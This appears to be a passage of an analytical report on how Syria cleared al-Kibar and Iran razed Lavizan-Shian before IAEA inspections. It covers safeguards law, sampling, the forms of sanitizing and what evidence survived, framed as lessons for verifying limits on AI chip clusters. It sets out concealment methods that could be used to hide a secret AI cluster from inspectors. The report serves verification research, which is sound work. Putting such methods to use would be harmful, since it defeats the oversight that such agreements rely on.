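# Razing and sanitizing suspect sites: al-Kibar, Lavizan-Shian and what they imply for AI clusters

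## How inspectors look for hidden nuclear work, and what sanitizing a site means

Sanitizing a suspect site means altering it so that inspectors find less there. Two governments have done this to whole sites where other states suspected secret nuclear work. Syria cleared the remains of al-Kibar, a building in the east of the country that Israel had bombed in September 2007. Iran razed Lavizan-Shian, a military research complex in Tehran, some months before inspectors came in June 2004. The inspectors in both cases worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation in the United Nations system that checks whether states declare their nuclear material and facilities. How much they could still learn depended on how late they arrived and how much evidence was elsewhere.

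An AI cluster is a large set of specialised chips, networked in one or more buildings, that trains or runs AI models. If states agreed to limit them, a government that had secretly built one would have the same motive to clear it out before inspectors came, and the inspectors would have the same trouble working out what had been there.

### The two sites

Al-Kibar, which IAEA documents call Dair Alzour, lies near a river in eastern Syria. Other governments alleged that the building there was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), they described a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core, a type that can run on unenriched uranium, and said it had not yet been fueled and was poorly suited to producing electricity. Syria maintained that the building was a military installation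 with no nuclear purpose. The bombing on 6 September 2007 exposed the site, and inspectors first entered it on 23 June 2008, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). The IAEA's board did not close the investigation until 9 September 2026, after a new Syrian government had led inspectors to the key sites, according to Zappei's *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (2026).

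Lavizan-Shian, a site named after a neighbourhood in north-eastern Tehran, housed a Physics Research Centre from 1989. Iran said the centre's purpose was to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the Ministry of Defence, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). *Iran Defies the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) calls the centre the core of Iran's nuclear weapons effort in the 1990s. An Iranian opposition group publicly named the site in 2003, according to Geospatial World. Inspectors first went there on 28 June 2004 and found the buildings gone.

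### What a state must declare, and where inspectors may go

A safeguards agreement is a treaty under which a state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and admits inspectors to check the declaration. The IAEA's (2004) list of Iranian breaches illustrates a state's duties. Iran had failed to report uranium it imported in 1991, what it did with the uranium, and the resulting waste. It had not declared a pilot enrichment plant at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company. It had also withheld design information for several facilities where it stored or processed nuclear material.

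The duty to declare a facility begins before any uranium arrives. Nobody alleged that al-Kibar had held fuel, yet the IAEA concluded that Syria should have declared the building. Military use does not exempt a site either. Syria argued that it owed no further information about al-Kibar because the site was military, and the IAEA answered that safeguards agreements of this kind contain no such limit.

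However, some work that matters for a weapon involves no material that a state has to declare. Iran had irradiated bismuth, a metal, to make polonium-210, which can help to start the chain reaction in some bomb designs. The IAEA noted that bismuth is not nuclear material that requires declaration. Iran similarly defended Lavizan-Shian by stating that no declarable nuclear material had been present there. With the buildings gone, the IAEA could not verify what anyone had done in them.

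Safeguards agreements were a weak tool against hidden sites, because routine inspections went to places the state had declared. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA set out to widen its reach, but some of the new measures required more legal authority. In May 1997 its board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, which a state may add to its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA, the main aim was to give assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state with a Protocol in force submits an expanded declaration covering all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle. The first declaration is due within 180 days, followed by an update by 15 May each year and quarterly reports on exports, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a summary by the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

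The Protocol also lets inspectors go to more places at short notice. In most cases the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' warning. The minimum is two hours for any place on a nuclear site that inspectors ask to see during an inspection or design check there, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). In exceptional circumstances the warning may be even shorter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. But the two-hour rule applies only at declared facilities, so a state gets at least a day's warning before inspectors visit a location it has kept secret. The IAEA also may not use these visits for general searches. Article 4 of the Protocol, quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153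 and 540*, bars it from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically" and allows selective access.

Inspectors who give a day's notice may still be refused entry. On 26 and 27 January 2020 the IAEA notified Iran under the Protocol that it wanted to take samples at two undeclared locations, and Iran refused. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at adjacent places or by other means, but Iran did not do that either. According to the IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), the refusal had lasted more than four months by early June. Inspectors gained access to both locations later that year.

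The IAEA can also request a special inspection under a state's safeguards agreement, even if the Additional Protocol is not in force there. It can do so when it judges that the state's information and explanations, together with the results of routine inspections, are not enough for it to do its job. A special inspection can cover places the state has never declared. Inspectors still need the state's agreement to enter, but if the IAEA's board rules that the matter is essential and urgent, a state that refuses is in open breach. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

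Neither of the first visits to the two razed sites took place on these terms. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force in 2008, and it called the access it gave at al-Kibar a transparency measure. Iran had signed a Protocol in December 2003 but had not ratified it, and the IAEA asked to see Lavizan-Shian "in the interest of transparency". In both places the inspectors largely depended on the government's permission and had little power to insist on a second visit or on seeing where the rubble had gone.

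### Environmental sampling

Inspectors on a site can take environmental samples. They collect dust, soil, water or vegetation, or wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories then search the samples for traces of nuclear material, usually uranium. Ordinary soil contains some uranium everywhere, so its presence alone doesn't show that nuclear work took place. Inspectors also need to know whether the uranium has been enriched or chemically processed. Natural uranium has the same mix of isotopes as ore in the ground, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction; enriched uranium has more. Uranium that people have processed chemically is called anthropogenic. Anthropogenic natural uranium has been processed but not enriched, and it suggests work such as making fuel for a reactor of the kind alleged at al-Kibar.

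Laboratories can sometimes also identify the process that produced the particles. In 2024 inspectors took samples at three Syrian locations with a suspected link to al-Kibar. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that some of the uranium particles found at one location were consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate to uranium oxide, an early step towards making fuel.

Even when inspectors find uranium, its origin can be disputed. Syria said the particles at al-Kibar came from the Israeli missiles, which the IAEA considered unlikely. Finding nothing can be weak evidence that no nuclear material was present. Soil and vegetation samples from Lavizan-Shian contained no evidence of nuclear material, but the IAEA cautioned that the razing would have made it very difficult to detect.

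### Sanitizing and camouflage

Diplomats and inspectors both use the word "sanitize", usually as an accusation. In 2004 a US State Department spokesman said Iran had a practice of trying to "remove equipment and sanitize buildings" (Iran Watch, *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on IAEA Disclosures Involving Iran (Excerpts)*). The Taipei Times (2012) reported Western suspicions that Iran was sanitizing Parchin, a military complex that inspectors had asked to visit, and Iran's envoy dismissed them as baseless. The IAEA has written of the "extensive sanitization and levelling" of Lavizan-Shian. This report uses the word to describe what happens to the evidence and leaves the motive open. Iran has given an innocent explanation for Lavizan-Shian, saying that the Ministry of Defence had to return the land to the city of Tehran after a dispute, and it gave the IAEA supporting documents.

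Sanitizing a site can take several forms, which leave different evidence behind. In salvage, crews remove equipment and material from a building. Syria told inspectors that it had removed equipment from al-Kibar that still worked after the bombing, and satellite images confirmed the recovery effort. Salvage mostly moves evidence elsewhere rather than destroying it. Demolition brings the structure down, and burial covers the wreckage with earth. The IAEA found that Syria had done both within seven weeks of the bombing. Buried evidence stays at the site, where a later government can dig it up.

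Soil removal is more thorough, because crews cart away the surface of the ground and any rubble, along with the particles in both. Iran trucked the rubble from Lavizan-Shian elsewhere and, according to Albright and colleagues, refused the IAEA's request to sample it. Inspectors in that position have to find where the rubble was dumped before they can test it.

Washing cleans the surfaces of a building or equipment and leaves it intact. This is hard to interpret because nuclear laboratories also wash contaminated equipment for routine safety reasons. According to Iran, its staff dismantled the shielded cabinets in which they had separated plutonium, decontaminated them, and sent them to a nuclear centre at Esfahan for storage in 2000. Rebuilding gives a site a new appearance or function. Syria put up a new building over the buried rubble at al-Kibar, according to the Washington Institute.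 It also removed sections of the pipe that had carried water back to the river, and connected the pumps to a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres away. These changes would have made the pumps easier to explain to anyone who saw only the later layout.

Camouflage differs from sanitizing in that it protects a site while the owner keeps building or using it. The IAEA found that, before the bombing, Syria had tried to disguise the shape of the al-Kibar building with extra sections of wall and roof. Sanitizing usually means giving up the site, so a state has little reason to begin until it believes the secret is out. The two can overlap, as when Syria covered parts of the wrecked building while its crews salvaged equipment from it.

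### Exposure and the access interval

Exposure is the moment a state learns that others know or suspect what a site is for. It can come through a bombing, a press conference or a letter from inspectors. On 2 May 2008 the IAEA asked Syria for access to al-Kibar and the three other locations suspected of links to it. Satellite images indicated that landscaping and the removal of large containers took place at those three locations shortly after the request. The IAEA said this might have been unrelated to al-Kibar and asked for an explanation.

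The access interval is the time between exposure and the inspectors' first entry to the site. The state has that long to clean up, and the interval can be far longer than any notice period.

| | Al-Kibar | Lavizan-Shian |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 6 September 2007 | 2003 |
| IAEA asks for access | 2 May 2008 | 22 June 2004 |
| First entry | 23 June 2008 | 28 June 2004 |
| From request to entry | 52 days | 6 days |
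| Access interval | 291 days | 6 to 18 months |

Iran let the inspectors in within a week of the request, but by then there was no building left to inspect. In Syria, most of the delay came before the IAEA had asked for anything. According to the IAEA's chronology, the United States handed over its information on the reactor on 24 April 2008, 231 days after the bombing. The IAEA complained in its reports about this late disclosure as well as about Syria's conduct. Even a strict rule on notice covers only the time between a request and the inspectors' visit, and in both cases the clean-up was over before the IAEA made its request.

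Inspectors waited far longer for access to the three related Syrian locations. The IAEA (2024) reported that its inspectors had entered two of them in late June 2024, sixteen years after the request.

### Evidence that outlasts a clean-up

Residual evidence is anything that remains after a clean-up, at the site or elsewhere, and shows how the site was used. The five kinds are particles, structures, moved equipment and material, records and imagery, and people.

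Particles are the microscopic traces that inspectors look for in environmental samples. Structures include foundations, pipes and power lines as well as walls, and their size and layout limit what a building could have been for. The pumps at al-Kibar could move enough water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor, far more than a missile building would need. In August 2026 inspectors confirmed that newly uncovered cooling infrastructure at the site was consistent with a reactor (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

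Equipment and material often survive because they are valuable, and a state that has moved them must keep hiding them. Iran later showed inspectors two items from Lavizan-Shian: a whole-body counter, which measures the radioactivity inside a person, and a trailer that had reportedly housed it. The inspectors took samples from both. Syria hid a much larger stock, about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in the form of fuel rods, at a site that the Assad government had never declared.

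A clean-up crew can't remove most records and imagery, because suppliers, shipping firms and foreign governments hold copies. The IAEA had no commercial satellite pictures of al-Kibar taken between the bombing and 24 October 2007, by which time bulldozers had levelled the site, so it relied on images from member states to see the wreck. Records also showed that Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA concluded only that it could not exclude a nuclear purpose.

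People remember what they built, bought or ordered, and inspectors can interview them. In January 2004, two of the scientists who had worked on Iran's bismuth experiments told inspectors that they had irradiated two targets and tried without success to extract polonium from one. Scientists can mislead, and a government can keep them away from inspectors for as long as it stays in power. The Assad government fell in December 2024. The IAEA learned from the new government's letter of 17 July 2026 about the site that held the uranium metal, and Liechtenstein reported that inspectors then had to tear down walls to reach it.

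## Al-Kibar: salvage, demolition and burial, and what was found later

Syria started building at al-Kibar between 26 April and 4 August 2001, judging by satellite images the IAEA examined, and was still building in August 2007. Israel bombed the main building on 6 September 2007. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has since called the reactor "almost completed", according to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026). Only the fuel had yet to be loaded, according to *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026). A reactor that has never run contains no spent fuel and hardly any of the radioactivity that builds up during operation, so Syrian crews could treat the wreck much like any other bombed building.

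### Seven weeks of clearing

Crews covered parts of the wreck, which may have hidden its features while they removed equipment and material. They took a significant fraction of it off the site, then demolished and buried the rest. The IAEA dated all of this to the seven weeks after the strike, using satellite images from other governments. Grossi said in September 2026 that it was "very possible" the Syrian authorities had also set off explosions to hinder an investigation, which would mean Israel's bombs did only part of the damage.

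| Step | Date | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Covering of the wreck, salvage | Between 6 September and 24 October 2007 | Images from a member state |
| Demolition, burial, levelling | Largely done by 24 October 2007 | First commercial images after the strike |
| Removal of sections of the return pipe, new pipe from the pumps to a water treatment plant | After the strike; no closer date | Satellite images and the inspectors' visit |
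| Landscaping and removal of large containers at three related locations | Shortly after 2 May 2008 | Satellite images |
| New building over the rubble | By February 2009 at the latest | A Syrian letter mentioning the "current facility" on the site |

24 October is the latest possible date, because only governments had pictures of the weeks before it. The IAEA needed their permission to show those pictures to Syria. It later offered to show Syria all the images it held. Syria declined, according to the IAEA's June 2009 report.

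Syria told the IAEA that two pump houses, one at the river and one on the site, formed a staged system supplying the civilian water treatment plant. This matched the layout that Syria created after the bombing, but the IAEA could compare it with the earlier layout, in which the pumps had no connection to the plant. In that earlier layout, the pumps' pipes could supply the building that Israel destroyed, and another pipe ran from the building to a point on the river downstream of the pumps.

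### The inspectors' late start

Nobody told the IAEA about the building until April 2008. Syria had never declared it, and Israel did not publicly acknowledge the bombing until March 2018, according to the IAEA (2025). Syria answered the IAEA's request of 2 May 2008 on 31 May, agreeing to a visit and environmental sampling at al-Kibar but not to visits to the three related locations.

The inspectors spent three days in Syria but only one, 23 June, at al-Kibar. Syria gave them unrestricted access to every building then standing on the site, but no documents on what the destroyed building had been for. In Damascus, Syrian officials argued that it couldn't have been a nuclear facility because the area's electricity supply was weak and unreliable, Syria had few trained people, and there was no large supply of treated water.

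By that day, 291 days had passed since the strike, and the ground had been level for at least 243 of them. Earlier notice alone would probably not have allowed IAEA inspectors to see the wreck. If the IAEA had made its request on the day of the strike and waited the same 52 days for entry, its inspectors would have arrived on 28 October 2007, four days after a commercial satellite photographed the cleared site. They would have needed both immediate information from the governments that had it and a much quicker answer from Damascus.

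Satellite images and other information suggested to the IAEA that installations at the three related locations might be relevant to al-Kibar. The IAEA's own letter may have alerted Syria, since the landscaping and the removal of containers at these locations came after it. The images could not show what the containers held, and Syria claimed the same military exemption for these locations as for al-Kibar.

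The IAEA asked for a second visit on 3 July 2008. Syria replied that the visit should wait until it had made "the necessary arrangements" with the bodies concerned. In August it said that any next step must depend on the sampling results. The IAEA delivered those results on 22 October and again asked for access to the three locations. On 11 November, Syria disputed the results and did not offer a visit.

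### What the 2008 samples contained

Several laboratories in the IAEA's network found a significant number of particles of anthropogenic natural uranium in the samples from al-Kibar. The finding was awkward for Syria, which said there had been no nuclear activity at the site, and for the governments accusing it, which had said that no nuclear material had yet entered the reactor.

In its November letter, Syria noted that the American allegation concerned a building that was unfinished and not in operation. It also questioned how much so few particles could prove. Syria wrote that one sample contained three uranium particles, while four others from the same place, all within 30 metres, contained none. It said the only explanation was that the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles, whose composition nobody had disclosed.

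The objection about the number of particles weakened when further analysis found more, which the IAEA reported in February 2009. It also said the uranium was of a type not included in Syria's declared inventory. The IAEA found a "low probability" that the missiles were the source, because the particles' isotopes, chemical composition and shape were all inconsistent with uranium munitions, which armies use because the metal is very dense. In 2011 it added the particles' distribution to these reasons, and found the same low probability that they had drifted in through the air.

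The IAEA had also asked Israel. Israel answered in December 2008 that it "could not have been the source of the uranium particles" and gave no details. The IAEA wrote again in May 2009 asking for specifics, and two years later it had received none. Syria never provided the munition fragments or its own analysis of the bombing, either of which might have supported its claim. The IAEA therefore had to judge from the particles themselves whether they came from the missiles. It found Syria's explanation unlikely, but as late as 2011 it could not say where the uranium had come from.

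The same samples contained graphite and stainless steel, which would have been weak evidence without the uranium. The alleged reactor would have used graphite to slow neutrons, which requires very pure graphite, but the particles were too small for the laboratories to test their purity. The types of steel were compatible with nuclear use, but other industries use them too.

A separate case in Damascus shows that the IAEA could check Syria's explanations when Syria gave it access. Routine samples taken in August 2008 at a small research reactor there contained anthropogenic (human-processed) natural uranium that Syria had not declared, and the IAEA considered whether it was connected to the particles at al-Kibar. Syria first said the uranium came from reference materials or a transport container, but sampling did not support this. Syria then said that staff had prepared tens of grams of a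 uranium compound from yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) produced at a plant in Homs. On 1 April 2011 inspectors visited Homs, took all the samples they had planned and met researchers. The results were "not inconsistent" with Syria's account, and within two months the IAEA was treating the question as routine.

### How the IAEA reached "very likely"

In November 2008 the IAEA could not rule out that the building was meant for a non-nuclear use. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, although its inspectors had not returned to al-Kibar between the two assessments. It based the firmer judgement on further work on images, samples and observations, and on Syria's failure to support its own explanations.

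Analysts first found that the building's dimensions in commercial images from 2001 to 2007 were comparable to those of a 25-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea, once they allowed for the considerable part that was underground. Syria had disguised the building's layout with extra walls and roof, but the bombing exposed it for a few weeks. Images from two member states, taken shortly after the bombing, showed a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, a containment structure, shielding for heat exchangers and a spent-fuel pond, all of which a reactor of this type would need. These images were still available after the remains were buried.

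Much of this evidence came from governments that had already made up their minds. The IAEA checked what it could, obtaining its own radar image of the building from shortly after the strike, which agreed with the governments' pictures as far as its resolution allowed. It said only that photographs of a reactor vessel, which one government had released with the allegations, were "not inconsistent" with its estimate of the containment structure's dimensions. From all the information it had, the IAEA estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels and that the reactor might have produced 25 megawatts of heat or more.

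The evidence on water and electricity depended less on other governments, because the inspectors had seen the equipment themselves. The river pumps had enough capacity for a reactor of that size. One of Syria's main arguments was that the local electricity supply was too poor for a nuclear plant. The pumps, which Syria had kept in service as civilian equipment, weakened that argument, because the inspectors saw all of them working and together they drew a significant fraction of the power that such a reactor would need. There was also buried high-voltage equipment at the site. The IAEA concluded only that the supply was "possibly sufficient".

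The site also suited a reactor, with stable ground, few neighbours, a river and a supply of treated water. This is weak evidence on its own, because many places without reactors have the same advantages. It is more telling that Syria's atomic energy agency had seismological data centred on the site in 1994, seven years before construction began, although the IAEA used the data only to assess the ground.

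Syria offered a different explanation, that the building had a missile-related purpose. The IAEA considered the building's layout and materials, whether its openings and hatches were suitable for moving or launching missiles, and how armies normally handle missiles. It judged missile assembly, storage or launching there unlikely. The water supply was also evidence against a missile-related purpose.

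Syria's purchases carried less weight in the IAEA's assessment. Syria said that the pumps were for civil water purification, a large quantity of graphite for its steel industry, and the barite for radiotherapy centres. The IAEA had acknowledged in 2008 that all three goods have civilian uses. The agency was also examining allegations about a North Korean trading company with an office in Syria and about contacts between the two countries' nuclear scientists, which Syria denied. In 2011 it could not confirm Syria's explanations, but its list of main findings covered the building, the infrastructure, the samples and the stated purpose, and did not include the purchases.

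The IAEA wrote in a footnote that absolute proof that a state has kept or broken its safeguards agreement is impossible, so it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. It called the case unique because the building had been destroyed, the debris had been cleared, several years had been lost, and Syria had not cooperated as required. It made no judgement about the three related locations because it lacked enough information to say what they were for.

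### Why no special inspection followed

The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection. Its reports of November 2008, February 2009, June 2009 and May 2011 do not mention this option, but they suggest some likely reasons why the agency did not use it.

Syria seldom refused outright. It postponed visits and answered some questions in letters that the IAEA called partial. The IAEA responded by asking for access as a transparency measure and offered arrangements to protect military secrets. While letters were still arriving, the IAEA could hope that cooperation would improve. That hope must have faded after August 2009, when Syria stopped responding on these issues.

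By then an inspection could also reveal less. Al-Kibar had been levelled, and the IAEA didn't know where the debris and salvaged equipment had gone, so without Syria's help it would have struggled to name a location for a special inspection. It had asked repeatedly since late 2008 to sample this material. The three related locations were easier targets, though somebody had already removed containers from them.

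The IAEA also had another way to press Syria. Its director general wrote to the Syrian foreign minister in November 2010 asking for prompt access. Syria replied in February 2011, promising to keep working on outstanding technical issues, but no substantive discussion of al-Kibar followed. The IAEA made its "very likely" assessment three months later. In June 2011 the board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe*. A refused special inspection would probably have led to much the same result. Even after the board's finding, the three locations stayed closed to inspectors until 2024.

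### Uranium at a related location, and hidden fuel

The first new physical evidence came from samples the IAEA took at the three related locations in 2024, with permission granted while Assad was still in power. The discovery of uranium particles at one of them became public in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). None of the samples came from al-Kibar itself, although AP's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) says they did. If Syria landscaped the locations in 2008 to remove traces of uranium, it did not fully succeed.

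In a confidential report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA said what the three locations had been for. According to AP, one was related to "conversion and/or fuel fabrication activities", and was presumably where the inspectors had found the particles. Another temporarily stored construction material. The third held construction materials on their way to or from al-Kibar, and Syria had planned to use it for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel. A state needs a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium that a reactor of this type makes in its fuel.

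The fuel itself was at a fourth location, not on the IAEA's 2008 list. Syria's new government disclosed it in its letter of 17 July 2026 and invited the IAEA to inspect it. The United States had brokered the arrangement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Nuclear Engineering International reported that Israel had threatened new air strikes if the site remained unsecured. Israel and the United States had been watching a facility called "Site 99" for two years, and two Israeli officials told Axios that the Assad government had stored material from the al-Kibar project there.

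Grossi announced on 18 August that inspectors had visited an undeclared location outside Damascus containing natural uranium metal. They also visited a place that stored large quantities of graphite, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that the inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. This material was much closer to use in a reactor than yellowcake, which is how earlier press accounts had described the hidden uranium. The rods already had their cladding, the outer casing that encloses the uranium in a reactor. The IAEA concluded that a plant in Syria had manufactured the fuel, which would also account for the scrap.

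This uranium metal was at "a connected location", as Reuters correctly says in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). AP's *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026), as Arab News published it, wrongly says that inspectors found it at the bombed site in 2024. The rods show that Syria had made fuel for a reactor, and they make a Syrian source for the particles at al-Kibar more plausible. Because the rods were found elsewhere, however, they do not show how those particles reached the site.

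The inspectors checked two more locations on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment. They took environmental samples there, and the results were still pending when the IAEA reported to its board on 1 September.

### The excavation at al-Kibar

By then, Syrian crews were digging at al-Kibar in coordination with the IAEA. Zappei said the site had been shut for 18 years, roughly the time since inspectors spent a day there in 2008. Inspectors returned on 29 August to follow the work and confirmed that the cooling infrastructure the crews had uncovered was consistent with that of a nuclear reactor. Grossi said the work "validates the long-standing evaluation", according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*.

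News reports differ on how far the IAEA's conclusion changed. Murphy (2026) wrote in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* that the IAEA had confirmed the site was "very likely" a reactor. AP quotes firmer wording from the same confidential report, in which the IAEA was "able to establish" that Syria had failed to declare nuclear material, facilities and activities, including a reactor under construction. The firmer wording matches the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), which describes a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon. The IAEA had described much the same reactor in 2011, but by 2026 the agency also knew of fuel, a fuel plant and part of the cooling system.

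On 9 September 2026 the board adopted a resolution, submitted by Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, stating that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Diplomats called the vote unanimous, and Murphy reported that it passed by consensus, meaning that no state objected. In the resolution, the board also asked Grossi to keep reporting on further developments, and excavation was still going on in late August, but Syria's state news agency presented the decision as the end of the matter (Fares, 2026, *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file, opens new phase of cooperation*). Syria has said that the uranium, which is under IAEA seals and cameras, will stay in the country.

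The decision left parts of the history unexplained. Grossi said he had no current instructions to investigate North Korea's alleged role further. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear proliferation, said that information was still missing about the full scope of the reactor and reprocessing project and about cooperation with North Korea. The European Union also urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Until Syria does, inspectors looking for other undeclared sites will not have the wider access rights that the protocol would give them, which they also lacked in 2008.

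### What burial preserved and what the new government opened

The evidence against Syria reached the IAEA in stages, and much of it did not depend on Assad's fall.

| Evidence | Where it was | When the IAEA obtained it | What made it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the wreck | With other governments | 2008 onwards | Those governments' decision to share |
| Uranium, graphite and steel particles | Al-Kibar | June 2008 | One day's access under Assad |
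| Pumps and electrical equipment | Al-Kibar | June 2008 | The same visit |
| Uranium particles linked to conversion | A related location | 2024 | Access granted under Assad |
| Buried cooling infrastructure | Al-Kibar | August 2026 | Excavation under the new government |
| Fuel rods, scrap and waste | Outside Damascus | August 2026 | Disclosure by the new government |

Burial did less lasting damage to the evidence than salvage or demolition. It hid the remains from satellites and from the inspectors who walked over them in 2008, but the cooling infrastructure stayed in place for nearly nineteen years, and anyone with permission to dig could have found it. The Assad government only had to keep withholding that permission, which was much easier than removing every pipe and foundation in seven weeks.

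Excavating the site can't recover what the crews salvaged from it. The IAEA asked for years to see the equipment they removed, and accounts of its 2026 findings do not list the reactor vessel or heat exchangers among the things it saw. Some of this equipment may survive. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the hidden site held uranium and debris salvaged from the reactor project, and the graphite store may also be connected to the project. Neither would show inspectors the condition of the building on the morning after the strike.

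The fuel was in a building away from al-Kibar, so digging at the reactor site would not have uncovered it. It stayed hidden because the IAEA did not know which building to ask for and the Assad government did not say, not because the reactor had been buried. A foreign intelligence service might eventually have passed on the location, but inspectors would still have needed permission to enter and break through the walls. They got that permission after the change of government, helped by American mediation and Israeli threats. They reached the fuel fifteen years after the IAEA, without seeing any fuel, had correctly identified the al-Kibar building as a reactor.

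## Lavizan-Shian: razed buildings, removed soil and evidence kept elsewhere

Syria buried much of al-Kibar where it stood, and a later government could dig it up. Iran carted away the rubble of Lavizan-Shian and much of the topsoil, so nobody can do the same there. The IAEA's later conclusions about the site depend on evidence that was elsewhere or that Iran moved: equipment in other buildings, purchase records, the uranium accounts of another laboratory, and documents that Israel took from Iran in 2018. In 2022 the IAEA concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal at the site.

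### The Physics Research Centre and the whole-body counters

Iran told the IAEA that three organisations had used the site between 1989 and 2004, beginning with the Physics Research Centre. It said the centre stopped work in 1998 and became the Biological Study Centre, which did biological research and some work on radiation protection. An Applied Physics Institute followed in 2002, mainly to draw on Iranian universities for the Ministry of Defence's teaching and research. The IAEA reported in September 2004 that Iran had listed eleven activities of the original centre but, citing security, had declined to list its equipment. With the buildings gone, inspectors would have known from such a list which items to ask for.

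Foreign governments noticed the centre's purchases years before anyone publicly named the site. According to Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*, a German ministry reportedly listed the centre in 1994 among bodies with harmless-sounding names that bought goods for military projects. In February 1998 the British government identified it as a buyer for nuclear weapons work but noted that it also did other business.

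The first public allegation about the site was that it was a biological weapons centre. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, made the allegation when it named the site in May 2003, according to Iran Watch's *Lavizan-Shian Technological Research Center* (2004). The nuclear allegation came up at a meeting of the IAEA's board in June 2004, partly because of the reported presence of whole-body counters.

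Such a counter detects radioactive material that someone has inhaled or swallowed. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, argued that a state should declare almost any site that needs one. Having a counter is a reasonable ground for suspicion but not proof, because hospitals and universities use them too. Iran said it had bought its two counters abroad. An American company, Canberra Industries, reportedly sold one of them directly to a university or hospital in the early 1990s under a US export licence. Iran also said that this centre prepared for nuclear casualties, and such work would have given it an innocent use for a counter.

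### When the buildings disappeared

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2003 | Opposition group names the site |
| 11 August 2003 | Satellite image shows large buildings standing |
| 21 October 2003 | Iran promises the IAEA a full picture of its nuclear activities |
| 18 December 2003 | Iran signs the Additional Protocol |
| 22 March 2004 | Satellite image shows no buildings and scraped earth |
| 10 May 2004 | A further image of the cleared site |
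| 22 June 2004 | IAEA asks for access |
| 28 June 2004 | Inspectors arrive |

The access interval was thirteen or fourteen months, counting from May 2003. The first two images place the razing within a 224-day window, and the IAEA's dating narrows it. The IAEA wrote in 2004 that Iran had razed the site after November 2003, and in 2025 that the levelling took place in 2003 and 2004. Together these put the start in December 2003, which leaves at most sixteen weeks for the clearance visible in March 2004. Iran was becoming more open with inspectors elsewhere during the same months.

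Geospatial World's *Iran satellite images raise nuclear questions* describes razed buildings, cleared ground and "features obliterated" in the March image. The obliterated features presumably include the roads inside the complex. Reuters' *Inspectors visit Iran's nuclear site* reported that all the buildings and much of the topsoil were gone. The images could not show how deep the crews had dug or where their trucks went, and both affect whether any uranium could have remained.

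Publicity about the clean-up helped to bring the inspectors. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the Institute for Science and International Security published the satellite images in a study that the IAEA used to ask for access. If Iran had emptied the buildings and left them standing, there would have been no scraped ground to photograph. The IAEA requested access three months after a satellite had photographed the bare ground, though the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, later wrote incorrectly that Iran destroyed the site after the IAEA had asked to investigate it.

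### Iran's explanation and what the IAEA could check

Iran has never denied razing the site. In 2004, it attributed the razing to a land dispute between the Ministry of Defence and the municipality of Tehran. In a June 2025 note, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran wrote that the municipality had taken the land to build an expressway and that Iran had given the IAEA all the legal documents in 2003 and 2004.

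The IAEA was still assessing the documents when it reported to its board in November 2004. If genuine, they could show that the city had a claim to the land and that the ministry had to leave, but not what anyone had done in the buildings beforehand, which the IAEA could no longer verify. They also would not rule out a second motive, since a ministry with something to hide might have welcomed an order to leave.

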